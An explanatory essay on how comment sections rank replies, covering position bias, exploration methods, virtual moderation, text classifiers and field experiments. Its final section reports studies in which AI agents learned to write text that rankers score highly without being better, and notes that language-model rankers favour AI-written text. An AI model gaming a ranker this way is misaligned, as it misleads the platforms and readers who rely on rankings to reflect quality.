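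Weighting weakens the training loop, and it also weakens the counting loop if the site sorts threads by the weighted votes. It doesn't require showing anyone a worse page. But it can't help a comment with no votes, because zero divided by any probability is still zero. It also doesn't remove the influence of displayed scores, and B's 30% is still the rate among people who read that far down.

### Swapping positions to measure reading

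The weights are accurate only if the reading probabilities are. If a site assumes that 1% of viewers read a slot when 2% do, it will estimate B's upvote rate there at 60% instead of 30%.

To measure how reading falls with rank, the site can swap two comments for a random group of viewers. A gets 80 votes per 1,000 viewers on top and 20 below. It is the same comment in both places, so its quality cancels out:

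$$
\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1} = 4
$$

The ratio for B is also 4 (240 divided by 60). The site can therefore pool swaps from thousands of threads, even if the comments differ greatly in quality.

Swaps give only the 4-to-1 ratio between the two slots, not the 80% and 20% themselves, but the ratio is enough for ranking. If votes in the top slot count once and votes in the lower slot count four times, A has 80 weighted votes and B has 240, so B still scores three times as high as A.

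If some people upvote a comment just because it is on top, the ratio also includes that effect. Suppose the top slot raises every comment's upvote rate by a quarter. A then gets 100 votes there instead of 80, the ratio is 5, and weighting by 5 corrects for both effects. This works only if the top slot raises every comment's upvote rate by the same proportion.

Slots that few people read are hard to measure. If 1% of viewers read the fiftieth slot, A gets an average of one vote there per 1,000 viewers. By luck it may easily get none, or get two, which would double the estimated readership. To bring the typical error down to 10%, the site needs about 100 votes from that slot, which takes about 100,000 viewers. Swapping only neighbouring comments disturbs the page less, but the site then has to multiply 49 ratios to compare the first slot with the fiftieth, and their errors accumulate.

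On the forum whose model always ranks jokes first, swaps would supply the comparison missing from the logs. With the numbers in that example, putting identifications on top for 10% of viewers would make even a model that ignores position rank identifications first. On a forum that already has the better order, swaps reduce the number of votes. B on top brings 260 votes per 1,000 viewers and A on top brings 140, so swapping them for 5% of viewers loses 6 of the 260.

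### Matched comparisons in existing data

Researchers outside a platform can't swap the positions of comments, so they look for comments that had similar chances of being seen. Two projects from 2020 did this in different ways.

*Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (Risch and Krestel, 2020) used 61 million comments that readers posted on the *Guardian*'s website between 2006 and 2018. By default, the site showed the oldest comments first, so votes didn't change the order, but early comments still got more votes. To remove that advantage, Risch and Krestel kept only the first ten comments under each article, because most readers never went past the first page. They calculated each comment's share of those ten comments' upvotes, then compared it with the shares of comments in the same position under other articles. For example, if the third comment under an article got 20% of the upvotes, it did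 well if third comments usually got a smaller share.

A small neural network then learned to tell the top 10% of comments from the bottom 10% by their text alone. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that used only a comment's length and 50% for guessing. Among the top comments, the network was worst at recognising jokes, and corrections were too rare to assess.

Comparing comments only with others of the same rank also hides any real difference between ranks. If the best-informed readers tend to comment first, the labels won't reflect that. Matching by rank doesn't change whose tastes the votes reflect, either. Comments popular with *Guardian* readers mentioned Labour more often and the Tories less often than unpopular ones did, and Risch and Krestel cite a survey in which 73% of those readers had voted Labour in 2017.

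Votes do affect the order on Reddit, where Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, collected their examples. They wanted a model that could pick the most engaging of several replies a chatbot might give. They trained it on pairs of replies to the same parent, posted no more than an hour apart, where one had clearly more votes or follow-up replies. The model gives each reply a score *h*, and the predicted probability that the first reply did better is

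$$
P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{h_1}}{e^{h_1} + e^{h_2}}
$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. Both replies are in the same thread, so the popularity of the community or the post can't explain why one did better.

But a lot can happen in a thread within an hour. In the beetle thread, the joke appeared 55 minutes before the first identification, so the two would form a pair, and the model would learn to score the joke higher. The entomologist's correction came three and a half hours later and wouldn't be in any pair. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that visibility and social influence may still differ within their pairs.

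Stanford researchers used a stricter rule for a collection of Reddit comments they released in 2023 for training language models. They included a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later, so a head start can't explain its higher score. This rule would exclude the joke and the first identification, but it also excludes every pair in which the earlier comment deserved its higher score.

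Matching weakens the training loop but doesn't help a comment already at the bottom of a thread. Language models have improved a lot since 2020, and a current one could probably predict these labels better, including any distortion that remains in them. A platform that controls its own ranking can do better by randomising it.

### Exploration

Weighting and matching make better use of existing votes, while exploration collects new ones by showing comments that the ranker doesn't favour. This weakens both loops, because overlooked comments get readers now and the votes they receive can be used to train the next model.

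The simplest version fills one slot with a randomly chosen comment. Suppose a thread has 500 comments and 200 viewers an hour, and 20% of the viewers read the random slot. The slot then gets 40 readers an hour, so each comment is read there once every 12.5 hours on average.

Bandit methods favour comments whose quality is uncertain. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler has to try several to learn which pays best. *Bandits for Recommender Systems* recommends these methods for news, ads and tweets, where new items arrive so fast that collecting data and retraining may take too long. Bandit methods also reduce regret, which is what a site loses by showing weaker items, because they shift towards the items that do best as data comes in.

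One bandit method, called upper confidence bound, is close to the reverse of Reddit's "best" sort. Reddit ranks a comment by the lower end of the range of upvote shares that fit its votes, whereas this method uses the upper end. For the beetle thread at two o'clock, Wilson's formula gives these ranges:

| Comment | Upvotes and downvotes | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 40 and 20 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
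| First identification | 10 and 1 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Entomologist's correction | 1 and 0 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Sorting by the upper end puts the correction first, where it stays until readers vote it down or another comment looks more promising. A worthless comment with no votes would also start at 1.00, so readers would have to read it too.

Thompson sampling makes the choice partly random. For each viewer, the program draws a plausible upvote rate for every comment and puts the highest draw first. The less evidence there is about a comment, the more its draws vary. The program needs a starting assumption, or prior, for new items. The common prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* that this amounts to expecting a 50% success rate, so the program shows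 weak items to far too many viewers.

Suppose readers upvote the best comment in a thread 5% of the time. Under the common prior, a new comment outranks it for 95% of viewers. After 20 people have read the new comment without upvoting it, it still comes first for about a third of viewers. With a prior that averages 2%, such as Beta(1, 49), a new comment would come first for only 8% of viewers at the start. The choice of prior matters more if the site updates its counts in batches, because a new comment keeps its initial advantage until the next update.

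A bandit method also has to account for position. If it counts every impression as a read, it will wrongly rate a comment as poor when the comment sat unread at the bottom for an hour.

### X's slot for posts that few people have seen

X's published code has included an exploration slot since at least August 2026. The documentation X published in May doesn't list one among its scoring steps, but Antipov reports that the August version described a "New-Author Boost". According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the program could pick one eligible post per feed and raise its score to about that of the fifteenth or sixteenth post. Mick describes different limits in early December.

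| | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Fewer than 1,000 followers | Fewer than 50,000 followers |
| Post | Fewer than 1,000 impressions and at most 24 hours old | In its first 2 hours or 200 views |
| Place in the feed | About 15th or 16th | About 16th |

These figures come from outsiders who read the code. Mick reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and Antipov notes that some settings depend on the viewer's experimental group.

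The slot is one of about 35 in a feed, so it affects readers little. But it is far down the page, and a post can fill it only if X's system has already picked the post as a candidate for that viewer. The system picks many candidates with a model trained on past behaviour, so the training loop can still keep a post out. By December, according to Mick, the slot also showed a post only to viewers who read its language.

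Mick says that early likes now decide which new post gets the slot. This may be the bandit option that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found switched off in the August code. That option draws a plausible like rate for each eligible post and picks the post with the highest draw. Either way, likes from such a short period depend heavily on luck. Suppose viewers like one post 2% of the time and another 1%. After 200 views each, the weaker post would have at least as many likes as the better one about 27% of the time. Choosing by early likes therefore brings back some of the counting loop that exploration is supposed to weaken.

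### Structured exploration for creators

Showing every creator equally often doesn't guarantee a fair result, because the order in which people discover creators also matters. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) models a platform whose users all agree on which creators are better. At each step, a user sees one creator and follows them only if they are better than every creator the user already follows. An average creator can therefore win a follower only by reaching that person before any better creator does.

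The researchers propose showing every pair of creators, in both orders, to groups of equal size. With three creators, numbered from best to worst, six groups see the pairs 1–2, 2–1, 1–3, 3–1, 2–3 and 3–2. Everyone follows the first creator they see, which gives each creator two groups of followers. The second creator in a pair gains followers only if better than the first, as in 2–1, 3–1 and 3–2. In total, the best creator has followers in four groups, the middle one in three and the worst in two, so follower counts rank the creators correctly.

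After this paired start, the site can go back to its usual recommendations. In simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 users, each creator ranked at least as high in popularity as in quality in at least 80% of runs. Without the paired start, the worst-off creator did so in 57% of runs when the site favoured popular creators and 58% when it recommended creators at random, so randomness alone barely helped. The paired start didn't leave users following worse creators.

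The benefit depends on starting early. In a version based on real ratings of 100 film noirs, it disappeared once the starting data included about 5% of the past ratings. With more than that, recommending popular films gave fairer results than the paired start.

The method suits a new comment thread because the thread has no history, but comments arrive over several hours and the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten comments form 90 ordered pairs. If people judge correctly 80% of the time, the researchers' formula requires 78 people per pair for a 95% chance that the better item comes out ahead, or about 7,000 people in total. If they judge correctly 60% of the time, it requires about 133,000 in total.

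Jaoua and colleagues tested their method only in simulations, and the accounts of X's code don't cover how its slot affects readers or authors. Yahoo trained its comment ranker on randomly altered orders, but the published results don't isolate the effect of the random changes.

An ordinary experiment on a live site would tend to measure the harm from exploration but not the benefit. Suppose half the viewers get an exploration slot and the rest don't. Only viewers with the slot see the weaker posts, but if the site trains one model on everyone's votes, both groups get the improved ranking. To measure that improvement, the site would have to train a separate model for each group and give each group its own set of posts.

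### Hidden scores and random order

Exploration can get a comment more readers, but they may still see its score and let it influence their votes. Hiding scores weakens this part of the counting loop and gives the next model cleaner labels, but it doesn't reduce position bias.

Someone with five minutes and 500 comments has good reason to want scores, though, to see which comments other people found worth reading. In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, vote counts may have helped people choose which science stories to open.

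A sorted page already gives readers much of that help, since they can start at the top. The site can also hide the score only while a comment is new, as Reddit has long allowed its moderators to do. Or it can hide scores from a small random group of readers and compare their votes with everyone else's to measure how much scores influence votes. If a high score multiplies votes by 1.2, the site can count each vote cast beside a high score as 0.83 of a vote, much as it corrects for position.

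Random order removes position bias without any weights, because every comment gets the same exposure on average. If the site shuffles A and B for each viewer, half the viewers read each comment, and 1,000 viewers give A 50 votes and B 150. That total of 200 compares with 140 when A is always on top and 260 when B is. Readers lose more in a long thread, because they would mostly read comments that a decent ranker puts far down. Shuffling works fully only if scores are also hidden, as Music Lab's randomly ordered grid showed. Reddit's "contest mode" shuffles comments and hides their scores.

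A site could limit this drawback by shuffling comments only for the first hour of a thread and then sorting them by votes. That would help comments that arrive together. In the beetle thread, however, the joke would be alone for most of that hour, and the shuffle would end more than three hours before the entomologist arrived. For late comments to have a fair chance, the site would have to give each one its own trial period, starting when it appears.

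## Predicting something other than the crowd's vote

Suppose everyone who opens the beetle thread reads every comment with the scores hidden, and 30% upvote the joke because it is funny while 10% upvote the correction because it is right. These votes contain no position bias or social influence, but ranking by them still puts the joke first. An upvote can mean that the reader agreed, laughed, or thought other people should read the comment, and the log doesn't record which.

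A site that wants helpful answers on top can predict something other than votes, such as an editor's or moderator's judgment or a language model's rating of the text. Facebook already does some of this by combining predicted likes with a prediction of whether a comment adds to the conversation.

### What editors pin and what readers upvote

Some newspapers let readers vote on comments while staff pin the ones they consider valuable, so researchers can compare readers' votes with staff's choices. For *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, Böwing and Gildersleve (2024) collected 1.2 million comments on 5,874 articles that the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* published in September and October 2022. Journalists, community managers and volunteers had pinned 0.5% of the comments to the top of their discussions.

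The researchers estimated how a comment's features related to pinning and votes. Extra readers bring a comment both upvotes and downvotes, so the ratio between the two is a better guide to readers' tastes than either count alone. The table shows how the odds of pinning and the ratio changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. The row for "you" compares comments with and without the word.

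| Feature of the comment | Odds that staff pinned it | Upvotes per downvote |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +73% | −3% |
| Harder to read | +14% | −2% |
| More sentences | +9% | −5% |
| Addresses someone as "you" | +24% | −20% |
| More positive tone | +15% | +4% |
| Author has more followers | +11% | +18% |
| Wording closer to the article | No clear effect | +4% |
| Posted later | −70% | +3% |

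Staff and readers both favoured positive comments and authors with many followers. Staff also favoured longer, more complex comments that addressed someone directly, while readers slightly preferred short and simple ones. The large effect of timing may reflect working habits more than taste, since staff who pin comments soon after publication can choose only from early ones.

Böwing and Gildersleve measured the overall gap by comparing the pinned comments in each discussion with the same number of most upvoted comments. They divided the number of comments on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of four comments that share three would score 3/5, or 60%. The average was 59.5%, while a similar comparison they cite from the *New York Times* found only 17.2%. The Austrian figure probably overstates the agreement, because pinning a comment lets more people see and upvote it, and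 staff may be more likely to notice comments that already have many upvotes.

Böwing and Gildersleve also trained models to predict upvotes and pins, and compared 66 ways of displaying the comments. They scored each by how strongly it favoured comments with a given feature, with 0 for a random order and 1 for the order that favoured them most. Ranking by predicted upvotes raised the score for varied vocabulary in the first ten comments by 0.42, more than ranking by actual upvotes did. It also made the first ten comments somewhat more negative. Comments with a varied vocabulary got more upvotes, but their downvotes rose even more. Real votes also depend on things like wit and accuracy, but a model can sort only by the features it receives, so predicted votes can give too much weight to whatever is easy to measure.

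### Virtual moderation

Few sites can afford to have staff judge every comment. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed virtual moderation, in which a trusted moderator judges a small sample of comments and a model learns to predict the moderator's verdict on the rest. Users still vote, but the model uses their votes as evidence of what the moderator would decide.

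Suppose the moderator would approve 30% of comments. One user, Anna, upvotes 60% of the comments that the moderator would approve and 5% of the others. An upvote from Anna is therefore 12 times as likely for a good comment as for a bad one, and it raises the estimated chance of approval from 30% to 84%:

$$
\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.60}{0.05} \approx 5.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{5.1}{1 + 5.1} \approx 84\%
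$$

Another user, Ben, upvotes 20% of good comments and 20% of bad ones, so Ben's upvotes don't change the estimate. Forty upvotes from people like Ben would no longer move the joke to the top. If a third user upvotes 10% of the good comments and 30% of the bad ones, an upvote from that user lowers the estimate to about 13%.

The method still needs readers, because Anna can't upvote a comment she never sees. In the discussion of the proposal, Christiano said that users' behaviour would be the main source of information, since the models of the time were not good enough to judge comments by their text. A language model can now give an unread comment a first rating based on its text.

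### Choosing which comments to judge

The moderator reads every comment in the sample, so position bias can't affect the verdicts. But it can still affect the model if the old ranking determines which comments enter the sample.

Suppose the moderator judges only comments that have spent an hour at the top of a thread. Many people read the ones with fewer than three upvotes but few liked them, and only 10% of those comments are useful. At the bottom of threads, nearly all comments have fewer than three upvotes because hardly anyone read them, and 30% are useful. A model trained on the moderator's verdicts would give these low-vote comments a 10% chance of being useful and leave them at the bottom, where the moderator won't judge them. The training loop therefore returns even though every verdict was correct.

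A random sample of all comments would avoid this, though the moderator would spend much of their time on obvious cases. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (2016) that moderators review the comments with the greatest disagreement. Dai wanted to combine Christiano's model with Vitalik Buterin's idea of having people bet on what the moderators would decide, so that bettors could correct the model where they thought it was wrong. One commenter on Dai's post objected that disagreement arises only if enough people know about a comment. For example, the entomologist's correction would never reach the moderator if nobody scrolled down to it.

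*Venire* (2024) describes a system that predicts how each moderator would rule on a case and recommends a panel when they are likely to disagree. In simulations, this worked better than choosing cases at random. But the best cases for a panel aren't necessarily the best training data, because a model can be confidently wrong about a comment and so never flag it.

A site can combine both kinds of sample and weight the verdicts to correct for the different sampling rates. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments are contested, and the moderator reviews half of the contested comments and 1% of the others, for a total of 198 verdicts. Each verdict on a contested comment then counts as 2, and each verdict on another comment counts as 100. As with votes from rarely read slots, the large weights make the results noisier.

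### Accounts that vote in a fixed pattern

Dai also pointed out a way to manipulate virtual moderation. An attacker creates several accounts and finds or posts comments that the moderator is likely to hide. The accounts vote on each of these comments in the same pattern, with the first always upvoting, the second always downvoting, and so on. The model learns that this pattern predicts a "hide" verdict, and the attacker can then use it to hide any comment they dislike. Because the model takes into account who cast each vote, this works even if the pattern has as many upvotes as downvotes, which would have no effect on a site that sorts by net score.

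Christiano replied that some learning algorithms limit the damage from such votes. For any given series of comments, these algorithms predict nearly as well on average as if they had ignored the attacker's accounts from the start. But he acknowledged that this guarantee treats the series as fixed, while an attacker can add comments to it. Suppose the attacker posts 1,000 junk comments with the pattern and later uses it against five good ones. The pattern is right 99.5% of the time, so a model that relies on it does well on average even though the five good comments disappear.

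Christiano argued that a site might still be better off than if the attacker had posted the junk without voting on it, because the votes help the model hide it, but agreed that the attack gives people a new reason to post junk that is hard to detect and called this a significant problem. The critics then described a worse version, in which automated accounts post so much junk that ordinary users tire of downvoting it, leaving the model with only the attacker's votes to learn from. Christiano answered that no forum can withstand someone with unlimited convincing fake accounts, so a site has to limit them, for example by charging for new accounts or relying on existing friendships.

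Buterin's proposal included another defence, a deposit that commenters lose if the moderators reject their comment. In the discussion of Dai's post, Christiano said that the deposit was what actually fixed the problem. One commenter replied that a forum with deposits would get very few comments. Another thought the concern about manipulation was exaggerated because most attackers aren't sophisticated. Christiano shared that intuition for the time being, but expected AI to make sophisticated manipulation easier. One commenter expected any solution to need many more verdicts from trusted people, while Christiano saw no theoretical minimum on the number required.

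Nobody in the discussion tested the proposal on a forum. The attack is more practical now than in 2016, since a language model can write junk comments that look harmless. The attack depends on the vote-predicting model using data on who cast each vote, so a ranker that uses only the text avoids it. Writers can still try to fool that ranker with their wording.

### Ranking comments by their text

Google's Jigsaw unit built three classifiers, models that rate a text for a particular quality. One rated constructiveness, meaning specific or well-reasoned points made without disrespect, and the other two rated curiosity and the presence of personal stories. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, tested them with 460 American news readers. Each participant saw ten comments on a political opinion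 piece and ten on a restaurant guide. One group saw comments in the order the *New York Times* displayed them, and each other group saw the ten comments that one of the classifiers rated highest.

The table shows average ratings of the comments on the political article. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, so the largest differences are about half a standard deviation.

| Rating of the comment section | *Times* order | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
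|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| Trustworthy | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Interesting | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |
| Likely to be hostile to newcomers | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.14 |

Personal stories made no significant difference there, and some participants found them emotional or biased. None of the classifiers made people significantly more likely to say they would visit the comment section again.

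For the restaurant guide, ranking comments by constructiveness raised the informativeness rating from 2.98 to 3.33, and no other rating changed significantly. Saltz and colleagues say that ranking by personal stories also made the comments more informative, but their reported average of 2.88 is lower than for the *Times* order. Participants wanted recommendations, and some complained that the comments ranked by curiosity contained only questions. A classifier that works for politics may therefore be of little use for comments on a recipe or a photograph of a beetle.

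Everyone in a group saw the same ten comments on each article, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have affected the results. The constructive comments were also typically the longest, and one participant found them "a little exhausting to read". Since the study compared only two articles, it can't show how reliably the classifiers would improve other discussions.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

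In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on real platforms. They recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add items in their feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election.

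The researchers randomly assigned people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. They measured polarization by asking participants how warmly they felt towards each party's supporters and how comfortable they would be with friends from the other party. The table gives each ranker's effect in standard deviations.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
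| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
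| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues say this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth.

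The effect is small, and the evidence for it isn't very strong. It was significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten outcomes the researchers planned to test. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at that level is about 40%. But the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, and an earlier experiment on X found a similar reduction of 2.1 points.

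Time on the platforms hardly changed. The rankers reduced it by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. A platform could therefore use a different target without losing much of its audience, at least on desktop computers.

Users' experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. Most of the decline came from the rankers Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), which put posts from unfamiliar accounts in people's feeds. The ranker that promoted bridging comments and demoted toxic ones had no significant effect on experience. It also reduced polarization and works on comments as well as posts, so it is the most promising of the five for a comment section. But people can become less hostile to the other party without the comments becoming more accurate or useful, and the researchers found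 no effect on knowledge of the news.

### Letting readers choose

Stray and colleagues chose what their rankers would promote, but a site can also let its users choose. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model label posts on X for 19 values, such as caring, achievement and novelty. Users could set the weight of each value in their own feed. Across 188 feeds reordered this way, the new order matched X's for only about 53% of pairs of posts, on average (Kendall's *τ* = 0.06).

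A random order would also differ this much from X's, so the low figure alone doesn't show that the new feeds reflected what people wanted. But participants could tell which of two unlabelled feeds followed their chosen values, although this became harder when they combined several. The experiments didn't test whether people would still prefer such a feed after months.

### Writing for the ranker

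Any target that writers can observe gives them a reason to write for it. People already post jokes to get upvotes, and a classifier that tends to favour long comments would encourage them to pad theirs. Stray and colleagues hope that writers would be more constructive if a whole platform adopted one of their rankers. Their experiment couldn't test this, because most of the writers' readers still saw the usual order. Saltz and colleagues didn't test it either, because they studied only readers.

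Writing for a person's approval can improve comments. Böwing and Gildersleve cite a study in which *New York Times* commenters wrote better comments after editors had picked one of theirs. A classifier may be easier to fool than a person, because it can give a high score to a comment that has the signs of a good one but isn't good.

The closest evidence comes from search. According to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), less successful publishers tend to imitate the top-ranked ones, whether the competitors are people or AI agents. *RLRF* (2025) trained AI agents to write text that one ranker would place highly, and found that their skill carried over to other rankers. Switching to a different model may therefore not stop writers who have learned to rank highly under the old one.

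*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when many writers adapt to the same ranker. A language model ranked documents in six areas, including shopping, news and debate. A program identified the five features that best distinguished the top tenth from the rest, and another language model rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to match them. The researchers repeated this 20 times, while a third language model rated the documents' quality.

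At the start, documents that resembled the winners were slightly better on average, but the features that the ranker rewarded became a poorer guide to quality. For web pages, the correlation between resemblance and quality fell from 0.20 to 0.10 over 20 rounds. It fell in all six areas, by an average of 0.07. In three areas, the researchers also tried rewriting documents towards randomly chosen features, and the correlation fell much less or not at all. The documents themselves didn't generally get worse, and in shopping they improved.

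The correlations were weak from the beginning, and the simulated writers had much clearer information about the ranker than commenters would. The ranker also never changed, whereas a site could retrain its model on new verdicts from a moderator. If 5% of comments used a new trick to fool the model, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten of them, and the moderator could mark them down.

Retraining can also preserve a classifier's mistakes. *CommentIQ*, a system for helping news moderators, shows them the model's scores before they decide and then retrains the model on their decisions. Suppose the model rejects 20% of useful comments, and moderators who see its scores agree with half of those rejections. The next model would learn to reject 10%, and the one after that 5%, so the error would fade. But if moderators read only the comments the model recommends, they never see the useful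 ones it rejected, and the error stays at 20%.

Language models may already have a bias of this kind. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* cites research showing that language models used as rankers favour text written by language models. On a forum with such a ranker, comments written with AI would rank higher, giving other commenters a reason to use AI too. None of these studies followed real commenters under a classifier long enough to see whether that happens.
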